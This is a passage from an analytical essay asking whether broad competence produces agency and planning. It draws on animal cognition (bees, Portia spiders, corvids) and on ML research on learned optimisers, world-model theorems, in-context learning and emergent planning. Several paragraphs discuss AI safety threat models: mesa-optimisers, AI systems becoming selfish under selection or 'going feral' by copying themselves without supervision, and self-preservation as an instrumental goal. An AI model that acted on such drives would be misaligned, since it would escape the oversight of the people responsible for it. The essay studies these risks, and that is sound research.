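A small lead for one site therefore grows only if ρ*x*ᵤ is greater than α. Without stop signals, an even split between the sites leaves too few uncommitted scouts to meet this condition, so any lead disappears. Strong enough stop signals return enough scouts to the uncommitted pool for even the slightest lead to grow.

### Is the colony an agent?

A bee swarm meets much of the definition of agency. It gathers information about several sites for hours or days, commits to one and suppresses the rest. Seeley compares this to models of primate brains in which groups of neurons build up evidence for different options and inhibit one another. A person can be an agent even though no neuron understands the choice, so the fact that a single bee doesn't know about the other sites is a poor reason to deny that the swarm is an agent.

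*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes ant colonies that weigh several features of a nest at once, and notes that a colony may sometimes make rational decisions when its workers do not.

A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site does little or no planning. Scouts measure each hole against inherited standards, and nothing in the process predicts how the colony would fare there next winter. The colony's aims come from natural selection. In the harvester ants that Gordon studied, colonies that foraged less on hot, dry days were more likely to have daughter colonies, and the daughters tended to cut back on the same kinds of days. Selection is therefore shaping how colonies trade food against water, without any ant having to understand the trade-off.

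A colony seems to be a limited sort of agent that chooses and persists but has fixed aims. This weakens any argument that a collection of simple parts will lack agency because each part does, since much of a honeybee swarm's agency comes from interactions between the bees.

### Spiders that choose a route in advance

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a *Portia* on top of a tower could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box, and a pan of water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from them and find the start of the correct walkway. Once it had left the tower, the researchers removed the lures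 so that it couldn't steer by sight.

Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway. Each had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus, so it could not have learned the route through reward. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar test in which all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider chose correctly more often than chance. Their brains are tiny, since even much larger spiders are estimated to have only tens of thousands of neurons.

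The spiders clearly choose a route in advance and remember it, but it is less certain whether they compare predicted outcomes. A spider could trace the walkway back from the prey with its eyes, remember where the walkway starts and go there, without imagining what would happen on either route. Cross and colleagues consider the ability innate, but even an innate procedure is flexible if it works, as this one does, on layouts that no ancestor saw.

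*Portia* is also an imperfect example of a narrow way of life. It eats some insects, and *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* calls its hunting the most versatile of any spider genus. It builds webs, stalks prey in the open and invades other spiders' webs, where it plucks the silk to control the owner's behaviour. It eats fairly few kinds of prey, but they behave in many different ways and may eat *Portia*.

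### Birds that hide food

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, depends heavily on pine seeds. In autumn it hides tens of thousands of them in thousands of places, and it finds many of them months later. Stephen Vander Wall showed in 1982 that the birds remember these places by nearby landmarks. When he moved the landmarks in part of an aviary, the birds missed their seeds by about the distance the landmarks had moved.

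In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three related species that rely less on hidden food. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations but had no such advantage with colours. Their memory for places therefore looks like one of the special abilities that Burkart and colleagues call modules, and is only weak evidence of flexible thought.

Western scrub-jays provide a stronger case. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues let them learn that one of two rooms never contained breakfast. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays nuts to hide, and the jays put more of them in the room without breakfast. That looks like preparing for the next morning's hunger, but critics reply that birds whose ancestors hid food for millions of years may have inherited rules for where to put it.

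### Planning or association?

Experiments with animals that don't depend on hidden food should avoid that objection. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained bonobos and orangutans to get a reward with a tool, then made them choose between that tool and useless objects an hour or more before they could use it. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath did much the same with ravens, which learned to put a stone into a device or to trade a bottle cap for food. The apes and ravens chose the useful object more often than they would have by chance. Both pairs of researchers concluded that the animals had planned.

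Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a model that learns from association and never looks ahead. The model stores two numbers. One, *v*, is the value of doing something in a given situation, such as picking up a bottle cap. The other, *w*, is the value that a thing has acquired by coming before something good, as a trainer's click does for a dog. After each action, the model updates both:

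Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, *w*′ is its acquired value, and α is the speed of learning. Value therefore spreads backwards from the food to the person who gives it, and then to the cap that the person accepts.

Lind set α at 0.2, the good food at 6, a lesser treat at 2 and the starting value of every action at 1. If the person starts with no acquired value and we ignore the small cost of acting, taking the cap is worth about 1.9 after five successful trades and 5.98 after 35, the number of training trials Lind used. Given only the cap and the treat to choose from, a simulated raven would then take the cap about 98% of the time. It would appear to show self-control and foresight without ever having compared two possible futures. When Lind removed *w* from the model, the simulated animals no longer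 learned to choose the useful object and took the treat more and more often.

The simulations also reproduced the ravens' advantage over the apes, which Lind attributes partly to extra training. But the model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone and overestimated how often two new apes would bring back a tool in a test that rewarded them without requiring them to use it. Lind concludes that association might explain the results, so they do not establish planning. His model does not cover the food-hiding experiments.

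He also argues that animal researchers underrate associative learning, since programs that learn in similar ways now beat people at Go and chess. This comparison is less convincing because those programs also searched through future moves.

Osvath and Kabadayi had answered earlier critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently sense, in areas for which evolution hasn't prepared it. Lind's model meets that definition, which suggests the definition is too weak to identify a planner. *Great apes can defer exchange* similarly concedes that its apes may have picked the right object simply because training had rewarded that choice so often.

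The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* still lists raven planning as disputed. But it argues that association can't explain everything, because chicks with no relevant experience will move away from something they want to get around a barrier. *Portia* also succeeded without relevant experience, on a first trial, so Lind's objection doesn't apply to it. In this respect, its success is better evidence than the ravens' near-perfect scores after weeks of rewards.

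### What a failure costs

Living things that achieve breadth or resilience without flexible individuals can usually survive many failures. Most B cells die without binding an invader. A large ant colony can lose foragers throughout the day, grouse raise many chicks, and bet-hedging plants spread their risks over many seeds. But large numbers are useful only if something can pick out the successes. A cell that binds a virus multiplies, and an ant that returns with a seed prompts others to go out. These signals have stayed reliable for millions of years because the job hasn't changed.

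*Portia* can't use this method because it may not get another attempt if it approaches a dangerous spider from the wrong side. The same contrast appears within a honeybee colony. The colony can easily spare a worker that gets lost, but it has only one queen to settle in a new nest, so hundreds of scouts may spend three days comparing possible sites.

Severe consequences for failure don't always favour thinking ahead, however. A slow escape is also fatal to a fish, but a predator's strike leaves time only for a reflex.

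## How much can evidence from animals show about AI?

Evidence from animals can't show that broad competence creates agency, because every animal already acts to survive and reproduce. The grey mouse lemur uses more foods and habitats than Madame Berthe's mouse lemur, but both look for food and avoid predators, as their common ancestor did. Comparing them shows how cognition varies among agents, but not how broad competence would affect a system that had no aims to begin with.

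Even among the simplest organisms, there is no species without aims to compare with the rest. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) counts bacteria as agents, because a bacterium swims toward food and away from poison. Some parts of agency, such as planning and persistence, do vary between species, so animals can still provide evidence about those.

Drexler thinks that AI researchers often carry assumptions over from biology without noticing. They imagine an advanced AI as an individual that exists continuously, learns from its own experience and pursues goals in the world. His contrast between evolved and engineered systems includes these differences:

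| | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| New individuals or copies | Birth and growth | Downloading a file |
| Source of learning | One individual's experience | Pooled training data |
| Spread of knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Usefulness for a purpose |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional |

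### How the costs change

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but developers can train an AI model once and copy it. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to do the work of about 7 million people on tasks its models could already perform. The estimate is very rough, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. In Stephens's model, learning helps when conditions change between generations, partly because animals don't inherit what their parents learned. Each copy of an AI model starts with everything the original learned in training and can use it as a stored response.

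This strengthens the case for fixed services, at least for common tasks. Suppose that building a service costs *C*, each use costs *s*, and working out a case from scratch costs *w*. The service is cheaper over *N* uses when

*N* > *C* / (*w* − *s*)

If *C* is $1 million, *s* is $1 and *w* is $6, the service pays for itself after 200,000 uses. That would suit a common task like processing invoices, but if a task comes up only 100 times, each use would have to cover $10,000 of the building cost. Developers can also spread the cost over many rare tasks by training one broad model, so copying doesn't especially favour narrow services. Copies share weaknesses too, so a million copies of a service can all make the same mistake, whereas a plant that produces varied seeds may lose only some of them in a bad year.

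A stored program also uses almost no power when nobody is running it, whereas an animal has to feed its brain all the time. Much of a model can stay idle even while it runs. The main model in *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. By Epoch AI's rule of two calculations per active parameter, it needs about 6 billion calculations for each piece of text, compared with 70 billion if it used every parameter.

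This removes much of the burden that made a large set of fixed responses a poor option for an animal, so it strengthens the case for services. Someone still has to build, test and update each service. Reasoning through a case also takes computation every time, though this often costs little compared with human labor. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 on a programming task for which an engineer might earn $50 to $100. At those prices, a company can often afford to have a model reason about a case that no stored response covers.

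Developers also choose what to select for. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish, because they vary, some do better than others, and the successful ones pass on their features. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions aren't enough to make systems selfish. They argue that AI development is more like domestication, in which breeders can favour docile animals. Developers can also foresee some effects of a change, borrow features from unrelated systems and redesign a system from scratch.

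This is a strong point for fixed services, since developers can reward a system for finishing a bounded job and stopping. The point would no longer apply if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich think such advanced systems would pose a grave danger. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) similarly treats natural selection as a proven source of selfish drives. The separate argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal doesn't depend on evolution, so evidence about domestication can't refute it.

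Choosing an objective for an AI system doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that a liking for sweetness can lead an animal to eat poisonous fruit, but that natural selection weeds out animals that keep making such mistakes. Developers who reward the wrong thing, however, have to discover the error themselves. Drexler accepts that powerful agents evolved from simpler systems and that troublesome agent behaviour could therefore emerge in AI unintentionally.

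Finally, an animal that meets an unfamiliar predator usually has to respond at once with whatever abilities it has, but an AI service can pass an unfamiliar case to a person. Drexler expects this will often be economical. If the service has probability *p* of making a mistake that would cost *L*, and asking a person costs *h*, it should ask when *pL* > *h*. With a 2% chance of a $1,000 mistake, the expected loss is $20, so paying $10 to ask is worthwhile.

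This also strengthens the case for fixed services, because they can refer some unusual cases to a person. But a service has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, which the tumour detector could not do, and the person still has to supply the judgment.

### Does judging relevance require a living thing?

Some biologists and philosophers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from these differences. They argue that broad competence in an open world requires judging what is relevant, and that only a living thing can do that. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make the argument roughly as follows:

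1. A living thing constantly makes and repairs its own parts, and dies if it stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, and this gives it goals.
2. Because it has goals, some features of its surroundings matter to it as opportunities or obstacles.
3. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, but knowing this doesn't reveal that its corner can crack a coconut.
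4. An algorithm can only combine categories that it already has, explicitly or implicitly. It also has no needs, so nothing matters to it.
5. An algorithm therefore can't improvise as an organism can, and general AI is impossible within the current algorithmic approach.

Roli and colleagues also apply this to robots. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and detect that it is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could tell which discovery was useful if it didn't already know how to open the coconut.

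Jaeger and colleagues also raise a problem of infinite regress. A system can use a rule of thumb to decide what to ignore, but it also has to judge whether the rule suits the situation. If it uses a second rule for that, it needs a third to choose the second, and so on. They trace the motivation to act at all to an organism's fragility and mortality.

If this argument succeeded, broad competence would logically require agency. Neither a collection of services nor a single trained model could achieve that competence, and living things would be the right source of evidence after all.

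The third step is persuasive, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to cover all work with a list of services. The fourth step is much weaker, because developers don't give a language model a list of uses for each object. Roli and colleagues reply that the training set-up still determines the model's categories implicitly, and that its designers choose what counts as success. But if "implicitly" covers everything a trained model turns out to be able to do, no achievement could count against the claim. A crow's senses and brain also limit what it can notice, yet Roli and colleagues accept crows' solutions to difficult tool problems as real improvisation.

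*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also argues that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, so its actions don't come from an internal history. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model does have such a history, in the weights it learned during training and the text of the current conversation.

Heylighen agrees that values first arose from self-maintenance but thinks language models get around the relevance problem. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers to a question, far too many to compare. A model instead uses what it has learned from human writing about what usually follows in similar contexts, and its attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one. Living people may have been necessary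 to produce the writing, but this doesn't mean the model has to be alive. As Heylighen points out, the electricity that keeps a model running plays no part in its decisions.

This also suggests an answer to the regress. A system doesn't need a rule for choosing every rule if training has already made it respond to the features that usually matter. What it learned can still fail in situations unlike anything in the training text, but people's experience can also mislead them in new situations.

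Theologitis and colleagues tested something close to the disputed ability. They based a system on an earlier theory of relevance by John Vervaeke (one of Jaeger's co-authors) and others. In one example, the system had to work out whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries, newspaper cuttings and other documents whose fictional writers often don't understand what they have seen.

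The system first summarised what each document contributed to the question, then reread each document alongside the summaries of the others. One document, a newspaper cutting, describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. The cutting seems to be of little use without the ship's log, which records that the captain planned to tie himself there. On the second reading, the system identified the corpse as the captain. It found all 13 victims, which none of the nine rival systems did. On two larger tests, it beat the strongest rival by about 20 and 8.4 percentage points.

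This is good evidence that a system without self-maintenance can revise its view of what is relevant as it learns more. It doesn't show complete independence, because people supplied the question, the documents and the two-stage procedure. The underlying model was probably also trained on *Dracula*, although most of the rivals used the same model and still failed. Current agents face a less structured version of this problem whenever they use an unfamiliar tool.

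Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can superficially mimic judgments of relevance, but deny that algorithms can capture the process completely. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that observation may never distinguish sophisticated mimicry from true agency, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that treating organisms as agents explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to treat organisms this way, but if an imitation does the same work equally well, the work doesn't require a living thing.

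The argument also combines judging what is relevant to a given goal with choosing what to care about in the first place, but the first doesn't always require the second. A lawyer can judge which of 10,000 documents matter to a client's case without sharing the client's interests. That takes open-ended judgment, whereas choosing what to care about may require goals of one's own. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still says that the difference between organisms and AI is the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. That may be right about where current systems' goals come from, but people can choose the problem and leave a great deal of judgment to the machine.

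Comparisons of overall ability have also become outdated quickly. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues wrote that the best AI systems fell dramatically short of many animals in general intelligence, though they saw no reason in principle why machines couldn't catch up.

### What carries over from animals

Some of the evolutionary theory doesn't depend on survival. Stephens's reasoning about learning works just as well if success means processing an invoice correctly instead of leaving offspring. So unpredictability, the reliability of cues and the seriousness of errors still help to predict when stored responses will fail.

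For an AI service, the time between updates corresponds to a generation in animals. If tax rates change once a year, developers can update a tax service each year, and it never has to learn while in use. In a negotiation, the other side may change its position several times in an hour, so the system has to adjust during the negotiation. If conditions change without any pattern, learning won't help much, and a generous safety margin may work better.

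A stored response also needs a reliable cue to trigger it. Spitting out bitter berries protects an animal as long as bitterness usually indicates poison. Similarly, a fraud filter that trusts messages with a familiar company logo works until criminals copy the logo. *Portia* exploits this weakness when it plucks other spiders' webs. Engineers can measure how reliable a cue was in the past, but this tells them little about how reliable it will be once somebody learns to fake it.

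The cost of errors has a less obvious effect. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of missing a real danger and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Responding is the better choice when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to respond whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Heylighen gives a similar explanation for why people tend to see intention in natural events, since overlooking an enemy can be fatal while imagining one usually does little harm. A simple rule that responds to slight signs of danger can handle such cases well.

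A rule that acts on slight evidence of danger works badly when false alarms and missed faults are both serious. Shutting down a healthy power grid can cut off hospitals, and so can ignoring a real fault. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for a shutdown rises to a 50% chance of a fault, and changing the rule's bias can't make up for poor information. If the fault is also unfamiliar and the usual warning signs are ambiguous, someone or something has to investigate the particular case, even if running the grid is the system's only job.

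## Does training on many tasks produce world models and planning?

Researchers can test the effect of breadth more directly in machine learning than in animals, by training similar networks on few tasks or on many. Before most of these experiments were run, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect that variety in tasks would produce planning.

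Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is a search of this kind, because it looks for settings of a network's internal numbers that score well. The resulting network usually isn't an optimiser, just as a bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. But training could in principle produce a network that also searches, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

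Training on some tasks doesn't favor search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search would add nothing. In a varied environment, however, stored rules have to work in every situation that might come up, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

### Stored answers or a search

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidates in half, so ten bits pick out one candidate in 1,024. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each requiring completely different behaviour, and training has *P* bits of work to spend. Any work it spends on stored answers has to be divided among all *N* situations. Alternatively, it can spend *f*(*x*) bits building a search procedure that does *x* bits of work in whatever situation comes up. The total for each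 situation is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest.

The model leaves *f* unspecified. For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². The best value of *x* is then *N*/2, up to a limit of 100, where building the search uses all of *P*.

| Kinds of situation | Total with stored answers only | Best mix: stored answers | Best mix: search | Best total |
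|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 4,999.5 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 495 | 10 | 505 |
| 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With two kinds of situation, search is barely worth having. With 1,000, it makes the total ten times larger.

The reasoning resembles the earlier comparison between an animal with many fixed responses and one that learns. It has the same weakness, because one rule may cover many situations. If a single rule worked in all 1,000, *N* would in effect be 1. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model and admit that *N* is vague, since it depends on how finely the environment is divided.

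Training also has to be able to find the search procedure. It improves a network through small changes, and a partly formed search procedure may perform no better than none. Limits on running time favour stored answers too, because a search has to be run again on every use.

Training that favours compact solutions could also favour search, even without varied tasks. The directions through one long maze may take more space to store than a short program that solves any maze, so such training might produce the general program even if it used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make learned search less likely by training many separate AI services on restricted tasks, as Drexler proposed. The maze example is a reason to doubt that this would always work.

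### A proof about long goals

Hubinger and colleagues describe a pressure that may or may not prevail in a particular training run. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result. Under certain conditions, any agent that is good enough at achieving goals that take many steps must contain a world model, however its developers designed or trained it.

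The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent receives a goal, and its policy is the rule that turns that goal and the history so far into an action.

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. Cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to a charger has a depth of three. The failure rate, *d*, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and *d* is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The requirement applies to every goal up to a maximum depth, *n*.

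Let *P* be the probability that a particular action, taken in a particular state, leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate, *P̂*, that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

| True probability *P* | Failure rate *d* | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
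| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5,001 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Making the goals about four times as deep halves the error. Even an agent with a failure rate of 99% must contain fairly accurate information if it keeps to that rate on goals 5,001 steps deep. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.01, even an error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all.

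The proof gives the agent a series of choices. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer asks the robot to push the door ten times and get it to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the observer can tell from that action which one the robot is pursuing.

When *r* is 6, the better choice is "more than six", which has a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, the better choice is "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches at seven, and the observer can estimate the probability as 7/10. More pushes give a more precise estimate. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. The observer can reconstruct the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every action in every state.

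Richens and colleagues tried this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agent gained experience, it managed deeper goals and the reconstructed model became more accurate, with average error shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstruction still worked well. This suggests the result doesn't depend on unrealistically reliable agents, at least in a very small world.

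A second theorem covers purely myopic agents, which only handle goals they must achieve with their next action. Such an agent can perform perfectly without containing any information about the probabilities. To reach a neighbouring room in one step, for example, it only needs to take the action most likely to get it there, whether that action works 30% or 90% of the time.

Together, the two theorems show that an agent's need for a world model depends more on the length of its goals than on their number. An agent could handle every possible one-step goal in its environment, and so be broad in one sense, without needing a world model. An agent that handles long goals does need one, even if the goals are all rather alike, since the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like the one about the door.

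### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

Inferring an agent's world model from its choices is harder when the agent acts partly at random. If it chose between the two results for the door by tossing a coin, it would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. With an even chance of success and 50 repetitions, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth if the failure rate is zero, and within about 0.18 if it is 0.4. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, goals with only two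 alternative sequences are enough to reconstruct the model. The original proof used goals with an enormous number of alternatives.

Strangely, the extension to hidden states implies that a competent agent must contain a model of the environment even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place. It only has to choose the more likely alternative at the start, but choosing well requires information about the hidden probabilities.

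This conclusion would fail if the goals referred to what the agent can observe. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could then perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes also thinks the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. These qualifications matter for practical systems because people usually judge an assistant by results they can observe and care how long it takes.

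### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that an agent already pursues the goals it receives, so it can't show that broad competence creates agency. It applies more naturally to a coding agent than to a base model, which has no goal to achieve in an environment. The goals also come from outside the agent, so a system that pursued any goal its user chose and had no goals of its own would fit the theorem.

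The proof also doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An observer could estimate how fast traffic moves on each street from the routes a taxi driver takes at different times of day, even if the driver chose every route by habit. A complete table of stored responses would also contain a world model in this sense.

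Whether that counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and even policies. Zhu distinguishes a policy, which gives the probability of each action in the present situation, from a forward model, which gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a certain action. The theorem shows how to calculate the forward model from the policy, given enough questions, but it doesn't show that the agent itself can do so.

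The difference between an explicit world model and information hidden in an agent's policy matters in practice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) accepts the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, but still treats world modelling as missing from current language agents. It therefore trains a language model specifically to predict how a software environment will respond to an action. Developers can use this model as a simulator for training a separate agent, or combine the two in a single system. If the information hidden in a policy were as useful as an explicit model, there would be much less reason to build one.

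### When variety defeats memorising

The theorem describes agents that are already competent, but experiments can show what training produces. One well-studied case is in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how this ability depends on the variety of tasks in training.

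Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed weights and added the results, with some random noise. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output. In training, the rules came from a fixed list. The researchers varied the length of the list and tested the network on rules that weren't on it.

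They could calculate the best possible predictions for two strategies. A memoriser compares the examples with the rules on the list and favours those that fit. A general learner uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to work out the rule from the examples, whether or not that rule is on the list.

With up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new rules. As the list grew, the network gradually became more like the general learner, with the clearest change between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training on the same list made the network more like the memoriser below that range and more like the general learner above it, where it handled new rules about as well as ridge regression.

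This is surprising because the memoriser would have scored better in training, so something about how the network learns must have led it to the general method. The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, which fits the idea that limited capacity discourages memorising. The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated, from roughly 32,768 rules with 16 inputs to roughly 65,536 with 32, even though the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

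Later work found a more complicated pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that a network that has learned the general method can go back to memorising if training continues long enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two separate thresholds in the number of training tasks. The first arises because adding tasks slows memorising but barely changes how long the general method takes to appear. The second probably arises because the network can store only a limited number of tasks.

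Two theoretical papers from late 2026 describe the same competition between general and specialised solutions. In the simplified model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a general solution appears first if there are enough tasks, then gives way to a specialised one. The general solution lasts longer when the tasks are more varied. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), errors on new tasks grow during training when there are few training tasks and shrink steadily when there are many. Variety therefore favours general methods, but a network with plenty of capacity may still end up memorising if it is trained for a very long time.

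According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), a network first learns what its tasks have in common and then learns the differences much faster. With enough variety in its training tasks, it can also solve kinds of tasks that could not have appeared in training.

These experiments are good evidence that broad training can produce flexibility, though all the new tasks in the 2023 study belonged to one mathematical family chosen by the researchers. They are not evidence of planning, because a network that fits a line to a set of points takes no actions and compares no outcomes. It is also unclear how to apply the numbers to language models, since nobody has a good way to count the separate tasks in a large collection of text.

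### A larger world to explore

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning on varied tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task had a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden from AdA. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might turn them into something else. AdA could attempt a task several times and remember its earlier attempts.

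Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. AdA's scores improved with more attempts on more than 80% of the test tasks. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 tasks designed by hand, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People could solve one task that AdA couldn't, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training.

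AdA needed more than a variety of training tasks. It learned much less when the researchers picked tasks at random instead of choosing ones of suitable difficulty, and it did not adapt with a simpler type of memory.

AdA's behaviour is closer to learning by trial and error than to planning. Its training algorithm also included a component that predicted rewards and the value of future situations up to four steps ahead. So even if AdA did plan, the planning might not have come from the variety of tasks alone.

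### Planning inside game-playing networks

A better example comes from a much narrower system that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game through rewards. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers had given it no component for predicting the results of its actions.

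They first trained probes, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity, and found representations of future moves. They then followed how these plans formed, and found that changing the plans changed the network's behaviour. The network's method strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time. The network also played better with extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect of a planner. This ability to use extra time appeared during training along with the plans.

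This is good evidence that training can produce planning without anyone building it in. But the network was trained only on Sokoban. The game's puzzles vary widely, so the result fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument if each puzzle counts as a different situation. It doesn't fit the idea that planning requires a wide range of tasks. As with the hunted prey in Mugan and MacIver's simulation, the structure of the problem seems to matter more than the range of tasks. Training a service on a single task may therefore not prevent it from learning to plan.

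Chess has been harder to interpret. In 2019, the best chess programs combined a network with a hand-built search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network able to play well without the hand-built search would probably have to learn something like a search internally.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level. It learned from ten million games in which Stockfish, a conventional engine, had scored the possible moves. The network scored each legal move and played the best one, without explicitly searching through possible replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Stockfish does search through replies, so much of the planning took place before the network played its first game. A stored skill can evidently replace much of the planning a system would otherwise do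 when it acts.

A network may still look ahead internally without a separate search program. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites 2024 work in which Jenner and colleagues found learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. That supports part of the 2019 guess, though looking a few moves ahead is much less than a full search.

Ma and Rui also mention experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks developed an internal picture of the board, and researchers could change what the networks did by altering that picture. Richens and colleagues would not count this as a world model, because a picture of the present board doesn't have to include any prediction of what a move will do.

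### Does a language model know how its line will end?

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, so it isn't obvious that they prepare for later words. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it to finish rhyming couplets. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a first line ending in "grab it", which the model followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

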